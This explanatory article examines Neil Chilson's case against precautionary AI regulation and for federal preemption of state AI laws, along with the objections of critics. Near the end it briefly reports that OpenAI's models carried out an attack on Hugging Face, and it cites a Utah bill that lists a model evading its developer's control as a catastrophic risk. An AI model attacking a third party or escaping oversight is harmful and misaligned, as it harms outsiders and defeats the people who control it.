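# Criticisms of Neil Chilson's Case Against Precautionary AI Regulation, and His Replies

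## What does Neil Chilson argue, and who objects?

Neil Chilson is an American lawyer and computer scientist who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies. He opposes regulating artificial intelligence before anyone has shown that it does harm, and he wants Congress to limit the AI laws that states may enforce. Since 2023 he has made that case to House and Senate committees and to the White House. His critics include consumer and civil-liberties groups, AI-safety advocates, state legislators, and state attorneys general, who usually enforce their states' consumer-protection laws. Many attack the policy he defends but don't name him.

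Chilson began as a software developer and later practiced telecommunications law. According to *About Neil*, his witness biography for Congress, he joined the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection and antitrust agency, in January 2014. There he advised Maureen Ohlhausen, then the acting chairman, and became chief technologist. *Neil Chilson*, a short profile from the International Center for Law & Economics, lists the title as "acting chief technologist." He then moved to Stand Together, the philanthropic network that Charles Koch founded, and later to the Center for Growth and Opportunity at Utah State University, where he was a senior research fellow in September 2023. By March 2024 he was filing comments with the federal government for the Abundance Institute.

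### Precautionary and light-touch regulation

Under precautionary regulation, lawmakers impose rules before harm is shown, on the ground that waiting for proof could do too much damage. Light-touch regulation relies mainly on existing law and addresses demonstrated harms.

A precautionary law might, for example, require a company that sells software for ranking job applicants to test it for bias and file the results before any employer could use it. Under a light-touch approach, employers could use the software at once, and applicants it rejected because of their age could sue under the same discrimination law that covers human recruiters. The precautionary law may catch the bias before anyone is unfairly rejected, but it also makes every seller pay for testing, including those whose software was fine.

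### The steps of his argument

Chilson's case for light-touch regulation starts from the breadth of AI. In *The Vibrant AI Competitive Landscape*, Chilson (2025) told a House antitrust subcommittee on April 2, 2025, that AI has applications in all industries and no agreed definition. Earlier, in *Testimony Before the United States Senate Committee on Rules and Administration*, Chilson (2023) illustrated the difficulty of defining AI with an imaginary campaign ad. An account manager asks ChatGPT for ideas and translates the script with Google's software. The camera uses an algorithm to find faces, an editing tool erases bystanders, and more algorithms choose who sees the ad. Congress was then considering a bill to require a disclaimer on political ads made partly with generative AI. Chilson argued that because no clear line separates generative AI from older tools, nearly every ad could end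 up carrying the disclaimer, and voters would learn nothing from it about whether the ad was true.

Chilson concludes that governments should regulate what people do with AI and leave the underlying software alone. In *Comment on Request for Information on the Development of an AI Action Plan*, a filing to the Trump administration, Chilson and Smith (2025) described AI models as general-purpose software that poses no inherent risk to consumers until someone applies it to a purpose. At an April 1, 2025 hearing, transcribed in the House Oversight Committee's *America's AI Moonshot* (2025), Chilson gave the examples of medical devices and cars, which contain a lot of software but are regulated as devices and cars. This premise matters a great deal because AI-safety advocates are worried about the most capable models themselves.

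Chilson also argues that most harmful uses of AI are already unlawful. In 2023 he pointed to the FTC's test for deceptive advertising, under which a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to that consumer's detriment. The test does not depend on the technology. The FTC applied it to a website in 1998 and, in 2023, to a scheme that promised high earnings from AI-boosted online stores. By 2025 he was arguing more broadly that existing consumer-protection, civil-rights and safety laws keep AI companies accountable. These laws are generally applicable, meaning they apply whether or not AI is involved, although lawyers dispute exactly which laws qualify.

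Chilson acknowledged a gap in his own example. The FTC's test covers commercial speech, and applying it to political advertising would be unconstitutional. For political deception, he relied instead on defamation law and on voluntary rules such as Google's requirement that advertisers disclose synthetic content.

Chilson argues that legislators who regulate ahead of the evidence write vague, expensive rules. His main example of vagueness is Colorado, which passed a broad AI-specific law (one that singles out AI or automated decision systems for regulation) in 2024. Chilson and Smith wrote that "no one knows how to implement" it, citing the governor's signing letter and a state task force's report. Chilson also told the antitrust subcommittee that compliance costs fall hardest on new and small firms, which cannot spread the cost of lawyers and technical staff as a large company can. He drew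 on the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that established firms often use regulation to keep competitors out. Chilson supported these claims about cost with theory and a survey of a crowded market, but gave no estimate of what any state AI law costs a company.

Chilson does not reject every new rule. In their filing, he and Smith proposed a federal review that would weigh a regulation's costs against its benefits and ask, among other things, whether it reduces "empirical and significant risks." A rule aimed at a serious danger that has so far only been predicted would have trouble passing that test.

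The burden of regulation grows, in Chilson's view, when each state writes its own rules. Supporters of federal limits use "patchwork" to describe differing state AI laws that a company must follow at once. Chilson and Smith counted more than 700 AI bills in state legislatures by the end of February 2025, and Chilson put the figure above 900 in April. Most bills fail, however. In *AI Federalism*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2025) found that the state AI laws then in effect placed no significant burden on developers, but accepted that premature rules can be hard to undo. Chilson told the subcommittee that some of the bills were helpful. He has praised Utah's AI law, which extends ordinary consumer protection to AI and lets companies try out products under a special agreement with the state. The first such agreement went to ElizaChat, a mental-wellness app for teenagers.

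A year later, in *Four Pages That Could Reshape American AI Policy*, Chilson (2026) added an argument about democracy. He wrote that a developer trains a model in one state and offers it in all of them. If California, Colorado and North Carolina each put different duties on frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models), the strictest state's rules could become the national standard, even though voters in other states had no say in them.

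In April 2025 Chilson therefore asked Congress to override restrictive state AI regulations and to limit developers' liability when other people misuse their models. He also wanted a "safe harbor," which he and Smith described as exempting developers that followed a set of light-touch practices from other state and federal regulatory requirements. Another proposal, a "right to compute," would let government restrict the lawful use of computing power only where it could show that the restriction was necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The safe harbor and the right to compute would bind federal regulators as well as states, so his program would do more than move decisions from the states to Washington.

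### Preemption from 2025 to 2026

Under preemption, federal law displaces state law. Congress can preempt state law expressly, as it did in 1978 when it stopped states from regulating airlines' rates, routes and services. Courts can also infer preemption where federal regulation is so thorough that it occupies a whole field, as they did for the construction and operation of nuclear power plants. Bullock uses both cases to show how much the scope of preemption can vary. After 1978, for example, states kept their laws on damaged luggage and airport zoning.

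The first big attempt to block state AI laws, known as the 2025 moratorium, was very broad. The House passed it in May 2025 as part of a budget bill. It would have barred states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, with no federal rules to replace them. Its backers in the Senate called it a "temporary pause," cut it to five years, added exceptions, including one for generally applicable laws, and tied it to federal broadband money. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

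Congressional Republicans tried again on November 20, 2025, this time through the annual defense bill. After that failed too, President Trump signed an executive order on December 11, as Ropes & Gray's *Trump Attempts to Preempt State AI Regulation Through Executive Order* (2025) recounts. A president cannot override state law by decree, as Loeb & Loeb's *President Trump’s Executive Order on “Ensuring a National Policy Framework”* (2025) states, so the order worked through federal agencies. It directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones and deny some broadband funding to the states that had them.

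Much of this resembled what Chilson and Smith had proposed nine months earlier. Their filing recommended an "anti-patchwork" executive order, conditions on federal funds, including money from the same broadband program, and a litigation strategy based on constitutional limits on state interference with interstate commerce. It is unclear whether the White House drew on their filing, and there is no readily found comment by Chilson on the order.

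The order had mixed results. Jung (2026) reports in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that by June 2026 only the Justice Department had met its deadline. X.AI sued Colorado in April over the law that Chilson had criticized, the department joined the case two weeks later, and within days the court blocked enforcement. Colorado legislators then moved to replace the law with a narrower one. But a lawsuit deals with one statute at a time, and Jung concluded that only Congress could preempt state laws broadly.

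On March 20, 2026, the White House released a four-page National Policy Framework recommending that Congress preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and create no new federal AI regulator. States would keep certain generally applicable laws and control over their own use of AI. Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) notes that the framework changed no law.

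Chilson immediately backed the framework, calling it "serious" in Reason's *Trump Just Released a Framework To Govern AI* (2026) and saying it was time for Congress to act. Four days later he signed a coalition letter, published by Independent Women (2026), that urged Congress to adopt the framework. In his April 8 essay, he cited the letter as evidence of wide support without mentioning that he had signed it.

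In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 260-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would stop states from "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model" (quoted in Mitchell, 2026, *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*). The ban would be much narrower than the 2025 moratorium: it would last three years and would not affect state laws on what happens once a model is in use. For instance, a state could not tell a company how to train a chatbot, but could still regulate how the company offers it to children.

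A Senate draft reported in September 2026 takes a different approach. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, negotiators wanted to override state AI laws while placing a duty of care on AI companies and letting the federal government block unsafe models. This would combine the single national rule Chilson has asked for with the kind of precautionary regulation he opposes. He appears not to have commented publicly on either the June draft or the September one.

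Congress had not enacted a national standard by early December 2026. Democrats won the November midterm elections and will control both chambers from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, written with Lisa Klaassen and Kate Klonick, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the change but thinks a federal standard could follow, along with tougher oversight of the industry. If Congress does pursue a standard, the main question for Chilson will be which federal rules he would accept in exchange for preemption.

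### The critics

Consumer and civil-liberties groups object that the federal plan protects companies better than it protects the public, as the Electronic Privacy Information Center argues in *White House AI Framework Protects AI Companies, Not People* (2026). State attorneys general of both parties object that preemption would take away laws they need to protect their residents, and VanDruff and Gorecki's *New Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) describes their resistance as extensive. State legislators fear losing the power to respond to AI's worst effects, as Route Fifty reported in *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) after the June draft appeared. AI-safety advocates object that Congress would stop the states from acting without doing enough itself about the dangers of advanced AI. One safety group made this objection to the June draft in Roll Call's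 *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

These groups were addressing the White House and Congress, but Chilson's April essay answers some of their objections without naming them. He disputes the charge of "blanket preemption", saying that six of the framework's seven sections deal with other matters, such as child safety and fraud, and that states would keep their generally applicable laws. He also rejects the charge that preemption amounts to immunity for AI companies because, he says, ordinary tort law would still apply to them. That second answer is harder to reconcile with his own record. In 2025 he and Smith asked for a federal limit on developers' liability for damage that third parties cause, and the framework, as Reason summarized it, would stop states from penalizing developers for other people's unlawful use of their models.

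Chilson does not reply in the essay to the safety advocates' fear of advanced AI, but he takes up that subject in a separate essay on superintelligence. Any reply he has made to the state legislators' complaints about the June draft is not easy to find.

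## Would existing law be enough if state AI laws were blocked?

Chilson's reliance on existing law makes sense only if that law stays in force once Congress blocks AI-specific laws. Lawyers could test this against the text of the 2025 moratorium.

### The coalition's letter and Chilson's reply

On May 19, 2025, three days before the House vote, the advocacy group Demand Progress and more than 140 organizations asked House leaders to reject the moratorium. The signers included the Consumer Federation of America, Mozilla and the teachers' union AFT. Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025) called the moratorium a "total immunity provision" and said a company could deliberately design a harmful algorithm and remain "unaccountable to lawmakers and the public."

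The coalition did not name Chilson, but he answered its letter point by point in a social-media thread. *Why Both Sides Are Right—and Wrong—About A Moratorium on State AI Laws* (Lichfield, 2025) quotes several of his replies. On immunity, Chilson wrote that tort law and general consumer protections would still apply, and that deliberately building an algorithm to cause foreseeable harm would probably bring civil and possibly criminal liability in most states.

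"Total immunity" was an overstatement under any reading of the bill, because federal law would still have applied, as Frazier and Thierer (2025) point out in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*. House members also added an exemption for state laws that carry criminal penalties, according to Tech Policy Press' *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*, although the coalition was writing about an earlier draft without that exemption. Whether state civil law would have survived is harder to determine and depends on how the House worded its exemptions.

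The coalition also argued that without AI-specific rules, regulators often couldn't learn enough about an AI system to enforce tort or antidiscrimination law against it. This objection is stronger because it accepts that the older laws would remain in force. A job applicant who doesn't know that software scored her has little reason to sue over the score. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents, but someone has to suspect a violation before suing.

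Chilson conceded that "SOME" requirements to tell customers they are talking to an AI might be affected. He proposed redrafting them so that all similar systems, AI or not, had to disclose their "key characteristics." That could preserve a notice at the start of a chat, but it is less clear how a state would write a neutral rule for a hiring model whose workings have no close match in ordinary software.

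Some of the coalition's evidence was weaker than its wording suggested. The coalition wrote of AI programs "making healthcare decisions that have led to adverse and biased outcomes" and cited Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023). Chilson objected that the study Axios described did not involve real patients, and he was mostly right. *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and Shepard, 2023) was a survey in which clinicians diagnosed sample cases of respiratory failure. Their accuracy was 73% on their own and fell to 61.7% when they saw predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to find heart failure in overweight people.

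OR Manager's *Study* (2023) reports that the cases came from actual patients, so Chilson's correction is itself slightly wrong. But the clinicians were answering a survey, and the AI only advised them. The study is therefore good evidence that a biased model can mislead doctors, but not that one has harmed a patient. It also found that explaining the model's predictions recovered only about two percentage points of the lost accuracy. This finding is awkward for the coalition, which heavily emphasized transparency, though it wanted transparency mainly for regulators.

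The coalition also wrote that there were many documented cases of AI having sexualized conversations with minors, citing press coverage of Meta's chatbots. The investigation behind that coverage, The Wall Street Journal's *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025), relied on hundreds of test conversations, some through accounts that gave the user's age as 13. The newspaper ran the accounts, so the tests showed what the chatbots would do if a child asked, though no child took part in them. Meta called the scenario "hypothetical," but it still stopped minors' accounts from using sexual role-play with its main chatbot. The Journal also reported that Meta's own staff had warned about the problem.

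The coalition's other source did concern real children. MPR News' *Lawsuit* (2024) describes a suit against the company Character.AI over a Texas girl who was 9 when she first used its chatbots and allegedly saw "hypersexualized content." Another chatbot allegedly told a 17-year-old that it sympathized with children who murder their parents. These were allegations when the coalition cited them, so "documented" was too strong a word.

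That lawsuit also supports Chilson's argument, because the families could sue without a new AI law. *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws* (Hendrix, 2025) collects comments from Chilson and other specialists. One of them, Jake Karr of New York University, called the moratorium "a bad law" but noted that people had had some success suing companies such as Character.AI under longstanding consumer-protection, privacy and tort law.

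The coalition's last argument was that the public would benefit from AI only if people had a reason to trust it. The coalition wrote that holding companies accountable had helped earlier technologies such as the automobile to spread, but it offered no evidence beyond that comparison. The argument also assumes that existing law does not hold AI companies accountable, which Chilson disputes. If he is right, people already have some reason to trust those companies.

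### How the House bill treated existing law

Under the House-passed text, published by the U.S. Congress, no state could enforce a law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The bill then exempted any law that met these conditions:

- Its primary purpose and effect was to remove legal obstacles to AI, help people deploy it, or streamline procedures such as licensing so that AI would spread faster.
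- It put no substantive requirement on AI, such as a design standard or civil liability, unless the requirement came from federal law, or came from a generally applicable law that treated comparable non-AI systems in the same way.
- It charged no fee or bond, unless the charge was reasonable, based on cost, and the same for comparable non-AI systems.

The word "and" joined the conditions. A separate exemption covered provisions that carry a criminal penalty.

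Suppose a company's chatbot tells users that it is a licensed therapist, and the state attorney general sues under a general consumer-protection statute. The statute forbids deceptive business practices and carries civil penalties, but it doesn't mention AI.

Chilson's reading would let the suit go ahead. He wrote in Hendrix's collection that the moratorium applies to laws that single out AI, and this statute does not. He thought it "equally clear" that the bill's authors did not mean to block general-purpose laws, though he allowed that there might be "some edge cases."

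Cody Venzke, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), reached the opposite conclusion in the same collection. He argued that a law regulates something if it controls it by rules, even if the rules don't single it out. Speed limits regulate trucks even though they also apply to cars. The consumer-protection statute therefore regulates the chatbot and needs an exemption. The statute charges no fee and probably treats AI like other technology, but its purpose is to stop deception, and it does nothing to promote AI. If a law must meet every condition to be exempt, the statute does not qualify, and the attorney general cannot enforce it against the chatbot.

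Venzke's reading fits the literal text better. The drafters wrote "and" between the conditions and "or" before the criminal exemption, so they knew how to mark an alternative. They also revised the section before the vote and kept the "and", which Venzke thought might mean it was deliberate. Matthew Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, also thought the text would stop states from enforcing existing laws against automated decision systems, but he suspected a drafting error.

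Chilson's reading fits better with what the bill's supporters said they wanted. At a hearing that week, according to Venzke, one representative insisted that consumer-protection law was safe and told critics to "read the freaking bill." Frazier and Thierer listed the conditions as separate exceptions, as lawyers writing for Inside Global Tech had done with the earlier committee version. Venzke's reading would also give the words about generally applicable law almost no effect, since few laws written to promote AI are also general laws that put requirements on it. And courts sometimes presume that Congress did not mean to displace traditional state powers unless it made that clear.

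A court might well have saved the statute for those reasons. But the attorney general would have had to win that argument before addressing the therapist chatbot, and the company would have had every reason to prolong the dispute. In his comment, Chilson relied on the authors' intent and did not discuss the word "and". The Senate removed the moratorium, so no court settled the point.

A redrafted Senate version of the moratorium from June 29 tried to exempt laws on children's online safety and on people's names, voices and likenesses. Arnold and Bullock (2025) concluded in *The AI Moratorium* that it did not seem to protect the laws its drafters had in mind. Better wording would not have satisfied Demand Progress and its allies, who had told the Senate on June 25 that no version of the moratorium was acceptable.

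### Laws about things only AI can do

Even if the exemptions were alternatives, the one for generally applicable law required a comparison with non-AI systems that "provide comparable functions." Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports, another contributor to Hendrix's collection, objected that some functions have no non-AI counterpart, such as realistic deepfakes, self-driving cars, facial recognition and software that screens thousands of job applicants. States write targeted laws for these because they are new, and Brookman expected courts to take years to decide which of those laws would survive.

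His example was screening job applicants, which human recruiters also do, and discrimination law covers them. But the House text called for a comparison with other "models and systems," and a human recruiter is not a model or a system. A state that wanted to require bias testing for hiring software would therefore have struggled to identify a non-AI product subject to the same requirement.

Scherer objected that the moratorium was too broad for any list of exemptions to fix. It defined an automated decision system as a computational process that helps to "materially influence or replace human decision making," which he thought would include software for scheduling meetings or shipping goods. On its face, he wrote, the moratorium would stop a school board from banning students from writing papers with chatbots, and a state from requiring a human to review an AI-recommended hospital treatment.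 Neither rule has an obvious substitute in existing law.

Chilson's general answer is to write neutral laws, as he proposed for chatbot disclosure, but how well that would work is uncertain. Tennessee's ELVIS Act forbids reproducing an artist's voice without permission by any technological means, but legislators passed it in 2024 because AI had made the imitations so good. Bullock (2025) uses the act in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* to show that nobody knows how a court would treat a neutrally worded law aimed at AI. A disclosure law rewritten as Chilson proposes would raise the same doubt. On Venzke's reading, neutral wording would not help at all, because the law still would not promote AI.

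Frazier and Thierer gave similar advice, suggesting that a state worried about AI discrimination in lending could strengthen its discrimination law for all automated decision-making systems that lenders use. But the moratorium explicitly covered automated decision systems, so a company could have challenged that law too.

Utah's AI law poses a problem for Chilson, who has praised it. Part of the law makes companies liable if they break consumer-protection law while using AI without proper disclosure. Utah also restricts what mental-health chatbot companies may do with users' data. Both provisions single out AI, so by Chilson's own test the moratorium would have blocked them, though the part of the law that helps companies try out products might have survived. In Hendrix's collection, Christabel Randolph of the Center for AI and Digital Policy used Utah as an example of what the moratorium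 could block. Chilson did not mention Utah in his comment.

Lichfield, a former editor-in-chief of *Wired*, partly agreed with Chilson. He thought the coalition exaggerated when it suggested that companies would escape all accountability. He also accepted that some state laws repeat older ones, and that Illinois did not need a separate ban on racial discrimination by hiring software because racial discrimination in hiring was already illegal. But he doubted that existing law would cover every case, since AI might enable harms that lawmakers had not foreseen.

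Lichfield therefore proposed a much narrower moratorium that would block laws constraining AI developers but leave states free to regulate how people use AI. He compared the difference to telling Ford what cars it can build and telling drivers how fast they can go, and he found that most state AI laws were like speed limits. This criticism should trouble Chilson more than the others, because he says governments should regulate uses and leave the software alone, and the broader moratorium would have blocked many laws that did that. Chilson does not appear to have replied to Lichfield, but the draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 makes a similar distinction between developing a model and using it.

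### The spell-checker and the Colorado law

Chilson has often complained that legislators define AI too broadly, and the moratorium's definition was broad too. He admitted in his comment for Hendrix that it could arguably cover advanced spreadsheets and databases. But he argued that while a broad definition in a regulation leaves businesses unsure whether they have to comply, a moratorium doesn't require anyone to settle exactly what counts as AI, because the only question is whether a state law singles out AI.

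His example was Colorado's 2024 AI Act. The act stated that calculators and spell-checkers did not count as AI unless they became "a substantial factor in making a consequential decision." "How's that for clarity?" Chilson asked. He added that if the law did regulate spell-check as AI, blocking it would be good.

The contrast is fair for businesses, since a company may be penalized for misreading a regulation but usually not for misreading a moratorium. But the moratorium would leave state officials guessing which laws they could still enforce and residents guessing which laws still protected them. Chilson's test also isn't in the bill, which never used the words "single out." He said the moratorium was meant to ensure that $500 million for modernizing federal computer systems was well spent, but the ban was not limited to laws affecting that money.

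The spell-checker example is also less absurd than it sounds. If an employer rejected every applicant whose cover letter contained three misspellings, the spell-checker would determine who got an interview, and there would be a reason for a law on automated hiring decisions to cover it.

But Colorado's own politicians came to share many of Chilson's doubts. They postponed the 2024 act from February to June 30, 2026, and Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14, 2026, so the original never took effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset* (2026). Robert Rodriguez, the state senate's majority leader and a sponsor of the replacement, called the original "pretty aggressive," according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

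Colorado's new law drops the general duty of reasonable care and the annual impact assessments. It still requires companies whose systems play a part in consequential decisions to make disclosures and keep records, as ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless X.AI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

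Chilson can fairly claim that Colorado regulated too early and had to start again. But legislators replaced the first law with another AI-specific one rather than rely on existing law alone. The new law is built around transparency, which the coalition had said regulators would lack without an AI-specific law. It covers automated tools that "materially influence" decisions. The 2025 moratorium's definition uses the same phrase, so the moratorium would have blocked the new law too.

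### The attorneys general

Chilson's position depends on state attorneys general enforcing existing law. In May 2025 a bipartisan group of 40 of them, including Utah's, told Congress that the moratorium was "neither respectful to states nor responsible public policy."

When Congress considered another ban that November, 36 attorneys general signed a second letter. Reuters' *Dozens of state attorneys general urge US Congress not to block AI* (2025) reported that they warned of "disastrous consequences." JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025) quotes their concerns about scams, "delusional generative AI outputs" that endanger mental health, and AI tools that engage children in "highly inappropriate ways." According to a summary from their national association, NAAG (2025), they asked Congress to work with the states instead of imposing a blanket ban.

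Kelley Drye's *State AGs Push Back (Again) Against Proposed State Law AI Ban* reports that the attorneys general also said a ban would stop them from enforcing laws they already have. If they meant AI-specific laws, Chilson would agree and say that this is the ban's purpose. If they also meant ordinary consumer-protection laws, then the officials who would have to bring the lawsuits were contradicting the claim that matters most to his case.

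Both sides cite legal guidance from state attorneys general. Frazier and Thierer quote a 2024 Massachusetts advisory saying that the state's consumer-protection, antidiscrimination and data-security laws apply to AI as they do to anything else. They take this as evidence that a moratorium would not leave a gap in the law. The coalition had cited the same advisory, along with others from California, New Jersey and Oregon, to show that attorneys general wanted to bring cases that the moratorium would bar. The advisories support Chilson's view that existing law covers a lot of what AI companies do, but they cannot show whether a later federal ban would leave that law in force.

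Some of the attorneys general would accept preemption on different terms. While the White House was preparing its executive order, Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, wrote to Congress that the best framework would preempt the states in most areas and let attorneys general enforce "sensible and effective federal standards" (*Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress RE*). He opposed broad preemption until those standards existed. His disagreement with Chilson is therefore mostly about what Congress should put in place of state law.

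Chilson does not appear to have replied directly to either joint letter. In January 2026 he signed a coalition letter, published by Independent Women (2026), that asked Congress to put a time limit on preemption to avoid locking in a permanent outcome before people fully understood the technology. A time limit would shorten any gap in the law, but until the preemption expired, state attorneys general would still need to know which statutes they could use against AI companies.

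## Should governments wait for evidence of harm, and states wait for Congress?

Even if preemption left ordinary tort and consumer-protection law intact, most of that law would apply only after someone gets hurt. AI-safety advocates think that is too late for the largest dangers. They want developers to assess those dangers and publish plans for handling them before releasing a model to the public.

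### Why safety advocates don't want to wait

Their argument starts from harms that no court could repair. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (HB 286, January 2026) lists several. A model could help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Without meaningful human oversight, it could carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder or theft if a person did it. It could also evade the control of its developer or user. The bill calls such a risk catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in property damage.

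Lawsuits come after such an event, and the threat of them may not deter a company enough beforehand. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a 1% risk of a disaster that would do $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. But the company can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is 1% of its worth, or $100 million. A precaution that removed the risk for $1 billion would therefore be worthwhile for the public but not for the shareholders.

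Developers also hold most of the evidence. They run the safety tests and see the early failures, and a regulator has no easy way to learn about a model that nobody outside the company has used. According to an analysis of California's SB 53 published on the legal site Lawfare, a few developers, such as Anthropic, already published detailed risk assessments voluntarily, while critics faulted xAI for opaque testing.

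Safety advocates conclude that the law should require disclosure in advance. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, was the first state law to require this of frontier developers. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and reports on their models, protects whistleblowers, and sets up a system for reporting critical safety incidents.

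Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, is skeptical of AI regulation in general, but he backed one such law, New York's RAISE Act, in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand* (2025). The bill was then awaiting the governor's signature. That version required developers that spent at least $100 million on training to publish a safety protocol and adopt "appropriate" safeguards against "unreasonable" risks of a disaster that killed more than 100 people or did more than $1 billion in damage. The state attorney general could sue violators for $10 million to $30 million.

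Salib was answering Kevin Frazier, Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein, not Chilson. They had complained that such laws used vague terms, overstretched state enforcers and could burden smaller developers. Salib replied that one could make these complaints about any law, and that RAISE did better than most. It exempted nearly all startups, barred private lawsuits and let each company choose its own safety measures.

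By May 2025, Chilson had made similar complaints in a letter against the bill, the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, which he signed with eight trade associations and policy groups. The signers called the bill premature and objected to its annual audits and to making developers liable when other people misuse a model. They compared that liability to holding a carmaker responsible for every accident on the road.

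That comparison overstates what the bill would have done. Carmakers are already liable for defective brakes but not for drunk drivers, and a rule against "unreasonable" risks would have left courts to draw a similar line. The signers' concern for "upstart model developers" is also hard to reconcile with the $100 million threshold. They made a better point when they asked why, if the most capable models are inherently dangerous, the bill exempted any of them, including those from EmpireAI, a project at the state's universities.

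One safety group, the Center for AI Policy, did answer Chilson by name, over a different bill. In 2024 he attacked the group's model legislation in a Reason article titled "The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI." In its *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* (2024), the group called his critique "deeply misleading." It said its bill explicitly exempted benign systems such as weather-forecasting models, and it disputed his account of how the bill would treat open-source projects. Chilson does not appear to have responded.

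### Chilson's reply on superintelligence

Chilson's fullest answer to fears of advanced AI is a book review, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, in Reason's February/March 2026 issue. It reviews *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent machines would wipe out humanity. They want governments to stop AI research worldwide and, as a last resort, to bomb data centers that defy the ban.

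Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as predicting and steering the world. Chilson objects that this builds their conclusion into the definition, because anything intelligent then tries to shape the world by definition. He argues that an economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict a commute without driving the car. Steering, in his view, also requires feedback, memory, persistent goals and some means of acting. He says language models only predict, and the parts of an AI "agent" that set goals and make plans rely on traditional software that engineers can interpret.

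He also thinks the world would resist a superintelligent AI that tried to control it. Markets, societies and ecosystems react to interventions, so the AI would have to keep adjusting. Some complex systems can't be predicted by a shortcut, even with more computing power, and the only way to find out what they will do is to let them run.

In an interview on The Federalist Radio Hour from around December 2025, Chilson said AI is "continuing a long trend of adding new capabilities to computers." He said that playing chess was the cutting edge of computing when he was first getting into computers in the 1990s, and that a phone can now beat almost anyone without people finding it sinister. Asked whether AI would enslave humanity, he said that these systems "don't have motives" and that he worried more about how people would misuse them.

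Chilson is right that a definition cannot show that a machine will have goals of its own. His description of agents is weaker, because in current agents the language model itself usually makes the plan and picks the next action, while ordinary software carries out its commands. Developers are also adding the memory, feedback and means of acting that he said steering would require. His chess comparison is weak too, since a chess program can only play chess.

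In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that its models were behind an attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Hugging Face had not known whose agents were responsible, and its chief executive asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study, as ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026) reported. The attack makes Chilson's distinction between models that predict and agents that act much less reassuring, though it does not prove Yudkowsky and Soares right.

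The same month, employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier," about developing ways to slow AI progress deliberately. The commentator Zvi recounts in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Anthropic endorsed the letter and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. Chilson does not appear to have commented publicly on the letter or on the Hugging Face attack.

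### Disclosure rules without the extinction argument

A reader could accept everything in Chilson's review and still support SB 53. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a worldwide halt to research, which would be hard to justify unless disaster were very likely. SB 53's requirement to publish a safety plan is far less burdensome, so a much smaller risk could justify it.

The disclosure laws also cover dangers that Chilson takes seriously. He ended his review by calling for "thoughtful governance that addresses real risks," and named cybersecurity, misuse and economic disruption. Using a model to make a weapon is a form of misuse, and HB 286 explicitly covered cyberattacks. Of the bill's catastrophic risks, only a model's escape from control depends much on whether AI could develop aims of its own.

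Chilson and Smith wanted federal reviewers to demand evidence of a risk, and the signers of the RAISE letter wanted proof that the bill's benefits would outweigh its costs. Whether or not AI could cause extinction, requiring such evidence first is partly circular for a disclosure rule. If the government needs evidence before it can require disclosure, and the developers have the evidence, then the developers largely decide when regulation can start, although outside researchers and whistleblowers also find evidence and some companies publish it willingly.

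It is harder to say whether disclosure makes anyone safer. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to verify that companies follow their plans, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Newsom himself said the law "does a little, not enough." A company could also publish a plan so vague that it is easy to follow. These weaknesses give Chilson some reason to doubt the benefits of disclosure, although ARI concludes that a federal standard should be stronger.

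Some people with politics similar to Chilson's have taken the opposing view. The Reason Foundation, the libertarian think tank that publishes Reason, praised SB 53 in *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* for leaving room for experimentation while giving the state the data to address risks as they emerge. No statement by Chilson that mentions SB 53 by name could be readily found.

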